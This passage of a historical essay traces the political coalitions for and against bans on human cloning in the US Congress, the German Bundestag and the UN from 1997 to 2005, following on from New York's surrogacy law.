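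Opposition to the bill was weak. Infertile couples and a few surrogates wrote letters, but Betsy Aigen, who ran a small agency, was the only broker to oppose it. Assemblyman Oliver Koppell made the best argument against it, pointing out that the health department, despite its alarm, had found only three cases with serious problems. Legislators who objected to surrogacy because of its risks should have taken that figure seriously, but it would not have persuaded those who objected to the sale itself.

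The statute, which took effect in 1993, voided surrogacy contracts and banned payment beyond expenses. Brokers risked a $10,000 penalty, and a felony charge for a second offence, while surrogates and the couples hiring them risked only a $500 civil penalty. In a custody dispute, judges could not hold a birth mother's decision to sign the contract against her, as the Sterns' side had done with Whitehead. These provisions reflected the feminist position more closely than the Michigan law did. The Catholic Conference supported the bill even though it allowed unpaid surrogacy, which the Vatican had a few years earlier asked legislators to prohibit.

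Congress did not pass the national ban that Rifkin had predicted. In New Jersey, a state commission studied the subject for four years, and legislators then introduced a bill similar to New York's in 1993. It attracted so little interest that they withdrew it in 1994. Scott calls the New York vote the high-water mark of the movement. Both New York and Michigan have since repealed their bans.

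## The fight over human cloning in the US Congress, 1997–2003

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within days members of Congress began writing bills to ban human cloning. Cloning became the second cause on which Jeremy Rifkin, whose campaign for a national ban on surrogacy had failed, sided with the Catholic bishops and the anti-abortion movement.

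The first of these bills carried a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, never came to a vote. By early 1998 a physicist had announced that he wanted to open a cloning clinic, and senators were debating two bans. Three Republicans, Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott, proposed to outlaw human cloning for any purpose, but the Senate rejected their bill. Two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, proposed a ten-year ban only on transferring a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus, but their bill never reached the floor.

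### The two rival bills

Congress took up cloning again in 2001, after two scientists and the leader of a religious sect said they were working on ways to clone people. *Cloning*, a legislative summary from the National Institutes of Health, counts twelve cloning bills in the Congress of 2001 and 2002. Seven would have banned only reproductive cloning, and five would have banned research cloning as well.

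Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and a physician, sponsored the most important bill of the second kind with Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat. It made creating a cloned human embryo for any purpose a crime, with a ten-year prison sentence and a $1 million penalty. It also banned the import of any product derived from a cloned embryo, so American patients could not have brought home treatments made from one abroad. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, introduced the companion bill in the Senate in January 2002. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, joined him as a co-sponsor a week later. The anti-abortion article *Senate Girds for Historic Debate on Human Embryo Farms* acknowledged that her voting record favoured abortion rights.

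In December 2001 Feinstein and Kennedy introduced a new bill that would have made it a crime to clone a human being but expressly allowed scientists to use the technique to produce stem cells. In May 2002 they joined Arlen Specter, Tom Harkin and Orrin Hatch in backing a single version of this narrower ban.

Brownback's bill would have made it a crime to create a cloned embryo, while Feinstein's would have let scientists make any number of them as long as they did not implant any. At a February 2002 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Human Cloning* (2002), Weldon argued that the narrower ban could not work. He said that once laboratories held large numbers of cloned embryos, a rogue doctor would sooner or later implant one in private, and the government would then have to decide what to do about a pregnant woman. When a reporter asked Specter what would happen to a child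 born in breach of his bill, he said he would not want to speculate. The Justice Department made a similar argument to Weldon's before a House subcommittee in May, saying that fertility clinics transfer thousands of embryos every year and that an agent in the room could not tell a cloned embryo from any other. The department worked for President George W. Bush, who wanted a total ban, but its point about enforcement does not depend on his views.

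Feinstein replied to the general worry that people also fear a trade in organs, and the use of organs from executed prisoners, but few propose to ban transplants. Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin who had served on President Clinton's bioethics commission, added that a slippery-slope argument would lead to a ban on IVF, because IVF is what allows anyone to handle human embryos outside the body. She also thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could already withhold approval from clinical studies that failed to keep track of their cloned embryos. Her point about IVF is a good one against politicians who accept fertility clinics, as most members of Congress did, but not against the Catholic bishops, whose Church rejects IVF too.

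### The House vote of July 2001

The House took up the bills on July 31, 2001. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning, and Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* records that it failed 178 to 249. The House then passed Weldon's bill 265 to 162. National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001) counted 200 Republicans, 63 Democrats and two independents in favour. Nineteen Republicans voted against the bill.

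Supporters of the ban often pointed out that some of these votes came from members who favoured abortion rights. Wesley J. Smith, a writer who opposed all human cloning, counted 21 such members in the Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows*. He included those who had voted pro-choice at least 75 percent of the time on the scorecard of NARAL, the main abortion-rights lobby. The next year *National Journal* reported that left-of-centre lobbyists had won over "almost 20" House Democrats who favoured abortion rights. Weldon told the Senate hearing that some of the pro-choice members who backed him had perfect scores from groups like NARAL. None of the three sources names the members, but the figures are consistent, especially if Smith's 21 included a Republican or two.

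The claim seems to be accurate, but the bill would still have passed, by 244 to 183, if all 21 members had voted against it. At least two thirds of the Democrats who supported it had abortion-rights records that fell below Smith's threshold. The pro-choice votes mattered mainly as evidence that a senator could support the ban without joining the anti-abortion movement, and Weldon used them that way when he told the senators that this was not an abortion debate.

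### How the opponents organised

*Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing 2001), in *USA Today*, reported that activists from both sides of the abortion dispute were lobbying for Weldon's bill in the same week of July 2001. They did not lobby under one name. *National Journal* suggested that the left-wing opponents might form their own umbrella organisation, but that left and right were unlikely ever to appear together at a press conference.

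By the following spring, three groups were campaigning on cloning. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) reports that they coordinated through e-mail and small meetings, so their campaigns were parallel rather than joint. Anti-abortion organisations, including the National Right to Life Committee (NRLC) and the Family Research Council, formed Americans to Ban Cloning, which opposed cloning for any purpose.

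Bill Kristol, the editor of the conservative magazine *The Weekly Standard*, led the second group, Stop Human Cloning. Its supporters included some scientists and patients who thought adult stem cells offered a quicker and more ethical route to cures. Its members talked more about equality than about embryos, warning that cloning research would help rich parents buy "designer babies". An affiliate spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements in North Dakota and Georgia.

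The third group, a left-of-centre coalition that supported abortion rights, had only a handful of lobbyists. Its members included Andrew Kimbrell's International Center for Technology Assessment and Richard Hayes's Center for Genetics and Society. Hayes wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning but only a moratorium on research cloning. He argued that he could support a woman who wanted to end an unwanted pregnancy and still oppose people who wanted to make genetic duplicates of themselves. The environmental group Friends of the Earth objected to cloning as a danger to nature.

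The National Right to Life Committee (NRLC), which had led the opposition at first, now publicly played down its role so that the newcomers from the left could approach liberal Democratic senators, who might listen to warnings about the environment or a market in eugenics. One supporter of the ban had told *National Journal* the year before that Democrats got scared when the religious right came out. Richard Doerflinger, who worked on the issue for the Catholic bishops, welcomed the left's arguments because they did not rely on the pro-life case.

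The NRLC was lowering its profile, however, without reducing its effort. From late February 2002, it and its affiliates ran radio advertisements against cloning in eleven states. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* quotes one aimed at North Dakota's two Democratic senators, which said that environmental and women's health organisations "not associated with the pro-life movement" also supported Brownback's bill. On television, Brownback spoke of "the commodification of the human species", a concern he said he shared with environmental groups.

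Judy Norsigian, who led the Boston Women's Health Book Collective and co-wrote *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, the best-known feminist book on health, had recruited the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the writers Barbara Seaman and Naomi Klein, but many other feminists declined to join. Katha Pollitt, who had criticised surrogacy in the 1980s, called Norsigian's belief that cloning threatened women "nutty". Other abortion-rights activists said cloning was not a reproductive-rights issue. Rosemary Dempsey of the Center for Reproductive Law and Policy took no position, but said her group would oppose any anti-cloning bill that put fetal rights above women's rights. Planned Parenthood stayed out of the cloning debate, as did the National Organization for Women, whose state branches had been active in the surrogacy campaign.

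### Rifkin's statement

Rifkin tried to show that many more people on the left opposed cloning. On January 23, 2002, he released a signed statement supporting "legislation to prohibit the cloning of human embryos", whether for medical experiments or for birth. The signers wrote that they might disagree about reproductive issues but agreed that nobody should clone an embryo as a "resource". They objected to the market in eggs, patents on cloned embryos, and the treatment of human life as manufactured products and commodities. They also recalled the eugenics movements of the early twentieth century and opposed a commercial version in the twenty-first. The next day the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "Some for Abortion Rights Lean Right in Cloning Fight".

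Accounts differ on how many people signed. Rifkin wrote in *The Nation* that sixty-seven did, while *The American Prospect* and Smith both gave sixty-eight, perhaps because they counted Rifkin. *Anti-Cloning Initiative*, a web page by Rifkin's own organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, gives sixty-four but lists sixty-five names, including his. The foundation may have removed a few names, since the list omits two men who told *The American Prospect* that they regretted signing or could not remember doing so.

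The surviving list of signers includes Norsigian, Hubbard and Klein, the feminist scholars Donna Haraway and Susan Reverby, and Susan Yanow, who directed the Abortion Access Project. It also includes the writers Norman Mailer and Wendell Berry, the religious thinkers Harvey Cox of Harvard and Huston Smith, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff and the cell biologist Stuart Newman. Not all the signers were on the left. The historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese had voted for Bush, and Wesley Smith described the signers in his article as "leftist activists" without mentioning that he was one of them. The list does not include Betty Friedan, Gloria Steinem, Phyllis Chesler, Janice Raymond or Gena Corea, who had all joined Rifkin's brief in the Baby M case.

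Rifkin admitted to Smith that he was "very uncomfortable" working with people whose other positions he opposed. He thought the dispute over cloning divided those who believe that human life has intrinsic value from those who measure it by its usefulness. He expected the dispute to matter as much to the coming century as slavery had to the nineteenth.

### The retractions

Within weeks some of the best-known signers had changed their minds, and *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, contacted several of them. Howard Zinn, the author of *A People's History of the United States*, asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues". Michael Lerner, the editor of the Jewish magazine *Tikkun*, said he had endorsed more than he believed. Quentin Young, a former president of the American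 Public Health Association, said he had misread a subtle text, and he signed a petition in defence of research cloning instead. Neither the sociologist Stanley Aronowitz nor the political scientist Benjamin Barber could remember signing. Aronowitz said that if he had, it was because he received a hundred e-mails a day and acted too hastily. Norsigian regretted letting Rifkin use her name.

Ronald Green, a Dartmouth College ethicist who had written a book on embryo research, called it "ethically irresponsible" to enter a major national debate without thinking. Charo said it was a poor showing for the leading academics of the left. Both strongly supported research cloning and had signed the counter-petition or were helping to gather signatures for it, so they had reason to play up the embarrassment.

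Their charge is fair to some of the signers. Rifkin wrote in his first sentence that the legislation would prohibit cloning for medical experimentation, and it is hard to see what Young found subtle in that. But he did not name Weldon's or Brownback's bill or mention prison, so someone who skimmed the text could have missed that he was asking Congress to jail scientists. The charge does not fit Newman, Hubbard or Chargaff, who understood the biology at least as well as Green did. Only about a tenth of the signers expressed regret or confusion to *The American Prospect*, though they were among the most famous.

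The idea that she had misunderstood the science does not fit Norsigian very well either. In the summer of 2001 she was already asking for a ban on reproductive cloning and a five-year moratorium on research cloning. Weldon nevertheless told the Senate that she had testified in support of his bill, and he quoted an article in which she and Newman wrote that "the line must be drawn here". When she withdrew from Rifkin's statement, she was returning to her earlier position.

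### The letter for a moratorium

Meanwhile, Hayes's Center for Genetics and Society was collecting signatures for a letter closer to that position. In *Center for Genetics and Society urges senators to ban cloning* (2002), McCullagh forwarded a draft to his mailing list on February 4, twelve days after Rifkin's statement appeared. The center sent its *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002) to senators on March 19 with about a hundred names. Norsigian, Lerner and the sociologist Todd Gitlin had moved from Rifkin's statement to the letter. Counting those who added their names later, eleven people on the foundation's list signed the letter. Zinn did not.

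The signers asked for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on creating cloned embryos for research. They argued that nobody needed a genetic duplicate of an existing person, and that producing cloned embryos on a large scale would make it more likely that someone would bring one to birth. They wrote that embryonic stem cell research could continue in the meantime because it did not yet need cloned embryos. A moratorium would give scientists time to look for alternatives, the public time to decide, and the government time to set up regulation. The signers also asked the United States to work for an international convention at the United Nations.

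The signatures show that the membership of this alliance differed from that of the alliance against surrogacy. Lori Andrews signed, although after the Baby M case she had warned feminists against attacking surrogacy contracts. Diane Beeson, a scholar whom Jennifer Lahl later interviewed, also signed, as did Daniel Callahan, who had co-written an article on cloning with Leon Kass. Abortion opponents did not sign.

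Individual signers gave their own reasons. In a press release, the Center for Genetics and Society's *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002), Andrew Imparato of the American Association of People with Disabilities said that disabled people were only beginning to gain full participation in society, and that genetic modification threatened people whom eugenicists had long devalued. Marcy Darnovsky, the Center's associate director, feared that people would come to treat children as objects to design for a purpose. Norsigian worried that too little was known about the health risks to the women who would supply eggs for the research. She told Leonard (2002), a *Boston Globe* reporter, that her objection had "nothing to do with the moral status of the embryo" and that she was not aligned with anti-abortion groups or the Catholic Church. She and more than a hundred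 other women's health advocates had signed another statement asking for a five-year moratorium.

Alexander Capron, a law professor who had sat on Clinton's commission with Charo, praised the way biologists in the 1970s had halted the first recombinant DNA experiments until they could assess the risk, then gone ahead under rules. Charo used the same history to argue against a moratorium. She told the Senate committee that many people in the late 1970s had called for an indefinite halt, and that if they had got their way there would be no biotechnology industry. Both can be right, since the halt Capron praised was short and the one Charo feared had no end date. The 2002 letter was weak on this point. Its signers listed what they hoped would happen during the moratorium but did not say who would decide that it had happened, and *The American Prospect* complained that this made their proposal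 hard to tell from Brownback's ban. Norsigian's five-year version did not have this problem.

The magazine also faulted the letter for describing a "lack of societal controls", because the FDA had claimed authority over reproductive cloning in the 1990s. The criticism is only partly justified. As *The American Prospect* conceded, the agency had no power over laboratory research that put nothing into a patient. Its claim to regulate reproductive cloning rested on safety, a basis that Kass had criticized as weak in 1997.

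Some people then withdrew from the second letter as well. Joel Rogers, a law professor at Wisconsin, decided that the organisers had misstated both the science and the politics. The sociologist Herbert Gans retracted because abortion opponents had "misused the petition" and so changed its political meaning. Michael Walzer, an editor of the socialist magazine *Dissent*, said he had known what he was signing but felt that it brought him too close to Brownback. Gans and Walzer objected to their allies as much as to the text, so a better-drafted letter would not have kept them. The Center complained on its website that newspapers kept writing about "strange bedfellows" without explaining how far its concerns differed from those of conservatives, and it linked to a letter Norsigian had written to the *New York Times* making the same point.

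### Patients, universities and companies

The supporters of research cloning had more money and a simpler message. Their main organisation, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, had about seventy member associations, companies and universities. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) represented more than a thousand companies and institutions, and sent chief executives to lobby Congress. The American Society for Cell Biology organised a petition signed by about forty Nobel laureates.

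Scientists hoped to clone an embryo from one of a patient's cells and derive stem cells that the patient's immune system would not reject. Doctors might then use these to replace cells lost to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injury. Patients' groups made this argument more effectively than the companies could. The Parkinson's Action Network planned a day of lobbying for its members in May 2002, and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation had the help of a Hollywood producer whose daughter had diabetes. The actor Kevin Kline appeared before Specter's subcommittee. Christopher Reeve, an actor paralysed in a riding accident, said that a ban or a moratorium would "slam the door" on research that could help millions. Daniel Perry, who ran an industry-backed group called the Alliance for Aging Research, said no senator wanted blood on his hands for having said no to medical research.

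Some advocates of research cloning also stood to gain financially. Two former senators lobbied for it, and one of them, Connie Mack, sat on the boards of two biotechnology companies. Columbia University, which held a seat on the Coalition's board, had earned at least $270 million from its discoveries since 1982. The University of Wisconsin held the key patent on stem cells. Irving Weissman, the Stanford scientist who chaired the National Academies' panel on reproductive cloning, had founded and sold two companies. A financial interest does not make the science wrong. Mack also had a personal reason to lobby, since he and several members of his family had had cancer.

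Weldon's doubts about the science were better founded than his critics admitted. He told the Senate committee that nobody had yet cured even a mouse this way. He also quoted James Thomson, the first scientist to isolate human embryonic stem cells, who doubted the technique would become routine because human eggs were scarce and the process was inefficient. Scientists in Oregon did not derive stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013. But in 2002 senators were hearing from sick constituents, and the possibility of a cure was enough to persuade many senators.

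Senator Orrin Hatch, a Mormon and a firm opponent of abortion, announced on April 30 that he would support research cloning. He argued that an embryo in the womb is a human being but an embryo made by cloning is not, and that research to help the living is "pro-life and pro-family" (Los Angeles Times, *Hatch Supports Measure on Cloning*). His record on abortion gave him more influence on the subject than most. A few Senate Democrats had already come to support a total ban, and at least one Republican had come to oppose it. The churches were divided as well. A board of the United Methodist Church, which supported abortion rights, backed Weldon's total ban. The Religious Coalition for Reproductive Choice pointed out that the United Church of Christ and the Union of Orthodox Jewish Congregations accepted research cloning (News World Communications, *Clergy tell senators support depends on cloning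 ban*, 2002).

### The Senate deadlock

In November 2001, Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had cloned a human embryo. Brownback then tried to attach a six-month moratorium on all cloning to a pensions bill, to press Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, for a debate on cloning. Daschle promised one but let several target dates pass, and by June 2002 both sides were counting votes.

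A cloning bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Cloning Receives a Makeover* reports a campaigner's estimate that 42 senators supported Brownback and Landrieu's bill, and Daschle's estimate that nearly 60 supported a ban that exempted research. Other reports that week counted about a dozen senators as undecided. These figures add up to more than 100, so at least one side was counting undecided senators as supporters, and neither could be sure of 60 votes.

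The talks broke down over procedure on June 12. Daschle offered a debate without amendments and wanted the Senate to vote on the total ban first. Brownback refused. He feared that once his own bill had failed, some of its supporters would vote for the narrower one to pass at least some restriction, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. Brownback also accused Daschle of breaking the promise of a full debate.

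He had good reason to fear that vote. Nearly every senator wanted to ban reproductive cloning, and 90 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll that May opposed it. But his most committed supporters would not accept the narrower Feinstein bill as a partial victory. According to NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002), the NRLC wrote to senators on June 6 that enacting the bill would be "far worse than no legislation at all", and that it would count any vote for the bill, even a vote to end debate, against a senator's record. The NRLC argued that scientists could create and destroy cloned embryos with or without the bill, but that the bill would also require federal agents to make sure none of the embryos survived. The Catholic bishops had already urged senators to reject it, and the Secretary of Health, Tommy Thompson, said he would recommend a veto.

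A bill that Brian Kerns, an Indiana Republican, proposed in 2001 could have met part of this objection. It would have punished anyone who cloned an embryo intending to implant it, and did not require the destruction of any existing embryo. The bill never got past a subcommittee. The NRLC would probably have opposed it anyway, because it left research cloning legal and would have removed the most popular reason for passing any cloning law. Anyone who wanted to stop research cloning needed to keep that ban in the same bill as the ban on reproductive cloning. The public almost unanimously opposed reproductive cloning, while the same Gallup poll found 61 percent against cloning embryos for research, a majority that patients' groups were working to reduce.

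The other side had less to lose from a deadlock, because privately funded research cloning would remain lawful. BIO backed the narrower bill, but critics told *National Journal* that the industry did so for convenience and would be happy to see every cloning bill die in the Senate. Scientists could not use federal money for research cloning because of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause that Congress had added to the annual health budget since the mid-1990s to bar funding for research that destroys embryos. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes that clause as about the only law on the subject that Congress has passed.

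A moratorium might have broken the deadlock, but those who could have arranged one never wanted it at the same time. In March, when the Center for Genetics and Society sent its letter, no Senate bill included a moratorium on research, and Brownback, Kennedy and Feinstein had all rejected the idea. By June Brownback was suggesting a two-year moratorium on all cloning. BIO wrote to Hatch that this was a tactic, because Congress finds it hard to lift a ban once it has passed one, and FASEB (2002), a federation of societies representing 60,000 biomedical scientists, called a moratorium "as harmful as a ban". In July the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Kass, voted unanimously for a permanent ban on reproductive cloning and ten to seven for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. This was close to what the left-of-centre coalition had requested in March, but by then the Senate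 had turned to other business.

In his last attempt that summer, Brownback proposed amending a terrorism insurance bill to prohibit patents on cloned human embryos. Rifkin's signers had complained of these patents, and abortion opponents could support the amendment too. Because it was unrelated to insurance, the Senate's 65 to 31 vote to limit debate ruled it out. That vote does not show how senators would have decided on the patent ban alone.

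### No federal statute

On December 27, 2002, Clonaid, a company connected with the Raelian sect, claimed to have produced the first cloned baby. Few people believed it, but members of Congress soon introduced new bills. Kass argued in "How One Clone Leads to Another" (*The New York Times*, 2003) that Congress's failure to ban something nearly every member condemned cast doubt on the country's ability to govern biotechnology at all.

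The House passed Weldon's bill again on February 27, 2003, by 241 to 155, after rejecting Greenwood's alternative. ProPublica's *House Vote 39* shows 42 Democrats in favour, down from 63 in 2001, partly because fewer members voted. Republicans now controlled the Senate, but it did not take up the bill. A minority could still block a vote, and Hatch, a senior Republican, was sponsoring the rival ban.

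The clearest test of the narrower ban, on reproductive cloning, came in 2007, when Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, brought it to the House floor under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. It failed by 204 votes to 213, with Republicans casting 182 of the votes against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*. Stupak reintroduced the total ban in 2009 with sixty Republican co-sponsors and two Democratic ones. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, proposed another in 2013.

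None of these bills became law. When *The New Atlantis* surveyed the subject in 2015, the United States still had no federal statute against human cloning of either kind, and Congress is not known to have passed one since. The FDA still claims that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission. Seven states, including Michigan and Virginia, banned all human cloning, while ten, including California and New Jersey, banned only reproductive cloning. More than half the states had no law on cloning, including Oregon, where scientists first derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

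## Cloning in the German parliament and at the United Nations, 2001–2005

Germany already had the law that American opponents of cloning failed to get from Congress. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to clone a human embryo for any purpose. It also punishes doctors who transfer donated eggs or carry out IVF for a surrogate, though not the women involved. Christian Democrats and the two main churches supported strict law because they hold that human life begins when egg and sperm fuse. Many Greens and feminists supported it because they distrusted the biotechnology industry. In 1985 Greens in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had helped to organise a women's congress in Bonn against genetic engineering and reproductive technology. Disability organisations also supported strict rules, in a country where the Nazi government had murdered disabled people within living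 memory.

These allies had worked together on stem cells before they took up cloning. In January 2002 the Bundestag had to decide whether to let scientists import embryonic stem cells. A Bundestag paper from that month lists the Social Democrat Wolfgang Wodarg, the Christian Democrat Hermann Kues and the Green Monika Knoche as the first sponsors of a motion to forbid this. Their motion lost to a compromise, also from members of several parties, that allowed imports of existing cell lines under strict conditions.

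### The motion of February 2003

In 2001 the German and French governments proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, leaving research cloning for later. The talks stalled in November 2002, and a few weeks later the Raelian sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby. On February 20, 2003, the Bundestag debated a motion for a "new initiative" at the UN. The governing Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens sponsored it together with their main opponents, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU. According to Wagenmann's *Aus für die internationale UN-Klonkonvention* (2004), published in a German magazine critical of genetic engineering, the motion asked the government to seek a convention prohibiting both reproductive and "so-called therapeutic" cloning.

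According to the minutes of the Bundestag debate, speakers went beyond the reasons one might expect of their parties. Maria Böhmer of the CDU first said that human beings are creatures, not creators, and that an embryo is a human being however a scientist makes it. She then turned to women and, citing the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch, said that treating the 17 million diabetics in the United States would take 850 million eggs, or fifty for each patient. Jaenisch had spoken of a new form of prostitution, and Böhmer expected the women providing the eggs to come mainly from the Third World.

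Reinhard Loske of the Greens made the same two arguments in the same order. He said research cloning would produce human life "or its precursors" and use it up as medical raw material. He granted that not everyone sees human dignity in a few cells in a dish, but followed the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's suggestion to treat an embryo in anticipation as the person it could become. His second argument was that a trade in eggs would reduce women to suppliers of raw material. He objected to reproductive cloning because it turned a begotten being into a produced one, the contrast Kass had drawn in 1997.

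Christa Nickels, another Green, said that medicine reaches its limit where people kill to heal. She denied that this view had anything to do with religious fundamentalism and traced it to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, by the left-wing philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. René Röspel, a Social Democrat, first discussed the hormones a woman must take to supply the eggs, then rejected the creation of embryos for research.

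Gudrun Schaich-Walch of the SPD came close to Sunstein's idea of agreement without shared reasons. She told members that some of them derived human dignity from their Christian faith, but others could derive it just as well from different convictions. The German constitution made this easier because every speaker could start from its first article, which declares human dignity inviolable. American progressives had no such text. Unlike Judy Norsigian, Loske and Nickels both objected on the embryo's behalf.

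The German Greens were also defending a law already in force, so the alliance did not require German scientists or patients to give up research that the country had previously allowed.

Supporters of the motion relied heavily on scientists who thought research cloning would never produce treatments. Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, the president of the German Research Foundation, had called research cloning the wrong track. Wolfgang Gerhardt, who led the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) in parliament, interrupted Böhmer to say that, if so, they could wait and see. She replied that politicians must not feed false hopes. Gerhardt's point is good, because doubts about whether a technique will work justify at most a moratorium. A permanent ban requires the argument about the embryo, or a reason to think the trade in eggs would be harmful even if the treatments worked.

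The FDP proposed a rival motion to ban reproductive cloning quickly and leave other cloning aside. Speaking for the motion, Ulrike Flach reported that a senior Foreign Ministry official, Jürgen Chrobog, had told a committee the previous week that the joint motion had no chance internationally. She compared its sponsors to people who load stones into a runner's rucksack to help him finish sooner. She also found it odd that the Greens and Social Democrats were adopting the position of the Bush administration, which demanded a total ban abroad while the United States itself had no national law. Loske also criticized this discrepancy, calling it a credibility gap.

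Hubert Hüppe of the CDU gave the main reply to the FDP. He said that banning only implantation amounted to a commandment to kill cloned embryos, which the German constitution could not permit. The National Right to Life Committee had made much the same argument to American senators the year before.

Nineteen Social Democrats and four members of the CDU and CSU said they could not support the motion because it ruled out research that might one day help patients. Four Greens issued a statement almost identical to the Social Democrats' but voted for the motion. The Bundestag adopted it, according to a Bundestag committee's recommendation of January 2004.

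### What the government did with it

Böhmer believed she had changed the government's strategy. It had wanted to negotiate in two stages, starting with reproductive cloning, but she said she had signals that it would now seek both bans at once. However, Christoph Matschie, who spoke for the research ministry, welcomed a ban "as comprehensive as possible", and Loske used a similar phrase. This wording would still allow a minister to accept a partial ban. In a newspaper interview published on the day of the vote, Schröder said that politicians still had to discuss whether to exempt therapeutic cloning. According to *Immer wieder Streit ums Klonen*, by Poltermann and Graumann, he had been arguing since about 2000 against what he called a politics of "ideological blinkers".

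The government's conduct at the UN that autumn reflected this ambiguity. It sponsored neither the draft against all cloning nor the narrower one, and it voted to postpone the decision. Kerstin Müller, a Green minister in the Foreign Ministry, explained that Germany was trying to build bridges to countries that already did the research. Wagenmann claims that Germany voted for the narrower draft, but the committee never put that draft to a vote.

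The parties behind the motion then quarrelled over whether to rebuke the government, which included the SPD and Greens, though they still agreed on cloning itself. The CDU and CSU had a separate motion demanding that the government enforce a worldwide ban on cloning embryos. In January 2004 the Bundestag's human rights committee, which Nickels chaired, recommended rejecting it. The SPD and Greens voted against it while asking the government to carry out the joint motion. When Britain licensed its first research cloning in August 2004, Wodarg called the decision a catastrophe, Nickels repeated the demand for a total ban, and the CDU and CSU called the decision unacceptable, according to CORDIS's *Germany pushes for EU ban on embryo cloning*.

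### The treaty talks in New York

The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) explains why France and Germany had proposed banning only reproductive cloning. They thought that a proposal to ban research cloning as well could never win the near-consensus a UN treaty needs, and that a treaty against reproductive cloning was worth having in itself and as a precedent.

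The General Assembly set up a committee on a convention against human reproductive cloning in December 2001. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*, an official chronology of the talks, names the five experts who addressed the committee's first meeting in February 2002. One was Carmel Shalev, who had defended surrogacy contracts after the Baby M case.

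Spain, the United States and the Philippines opposed the Franco-German plan with a proposal to ban all cloning at once. About thirty states supported them, according to Prat's *Klonen oder nicht Klonen*. The Holy See, an observer without a vote, took the same side. In November 2002 the Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, postponed the question for a year.

Costa Rica then submitted a full draft convention against every form of human cloning. By the autumn of 2003, forty-five states were sponsoring a resolution with the same aim, among them the United States, Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda. Fourteen others, including Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and Sweden, sponsored a text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research.

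Supporters of the total ban also warned of the danger to women. The journalist Irwin Arieff reported that Nigeria's envoy, Felix Awanbor, feared African women would be "easy targets" for scientists who needed embryos in enormous numbers. American feminists had raised the same concern, but Nigeria's government did so in support of the position of the Vatican and the Bush administration.

On November 6, 2003, before the committee could vote on either text, Iran, on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. Iran's envoy said states needed more time to study a complex and delicate issue, RFE/RL reported. Belgium and India spoke for the motion, and Spain and Uganda against it. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. Germany, France, Britain, China and Japan voted to postpone.

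Wagenmann blames Germany because the motion would have failed if the German delegate had voted no. The same is true of each of the other 79 governments that voted yes, but Germany's case is unusual because its parliament had asked for the total ban nine months earlier.

In December supporters of a total ban planned to force a second vote in the full Assembly, but delegates agreed instead to take up the subject again in 2004, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN to revisit cloning in one year*. Costa Rica's text for that session would have had states forbid all research aimed at human cloning until a treaty was in place. Britain's representative said his country was "profoundly disappointed" by the attempt to overturn the committee's vote.

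The two camps were no closer in the autumn of 2004. Wagenmann counts about sixty states behind Costa Rica's draft and twenty-four behind Belgium's. She adds that twelve African countries, which had favoured a total ban, switched to the Belgian side because they hoped for new treatments. On November 19 the committee gave up on a treaty and agreed to work instead on a non-binding declaration that Italy had drafted.

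### The Declaration of March 2005

The negotiators then disagreed over whether the Declaration should condemn the cloning of "human life" or of "human beings". Opponents of research cloning wanted "human life" because the phrase covers an embryo in a dish, while a government could take "human beings" to mean only people who have been born. The final text uses "human life".

The UN General Assembly's legal committee approved the Declaration on Human Cloning on February 18, 2005, by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it on March 8 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Seven more governments, including Nigeria's and Russia's, later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have raised the total to 91, still fewer than half of the UN's 191 members.

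According to the United Nations press release, the main clause of the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Both grounds come from the human dignity argument. The Vatican and the American anti-abortion movement most wanted the mention of human life. Another clause asks states to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity.

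The drafters mentioned the need to prevent the exploitation of women in the preamble, and in a separate clause they asked states to prevent it "in the application of life sciences". But their argument for banning cloning was human dignity, not the exploitation of women. A government could therefore satisfy the clause on women with rules about consent and medical care and still allow research cloning. The clause is also general enough to suit a regulated market, since it does not mention eggs or payment. Nor does it mention surrogacy, which campaigners took to the UN two decades later.

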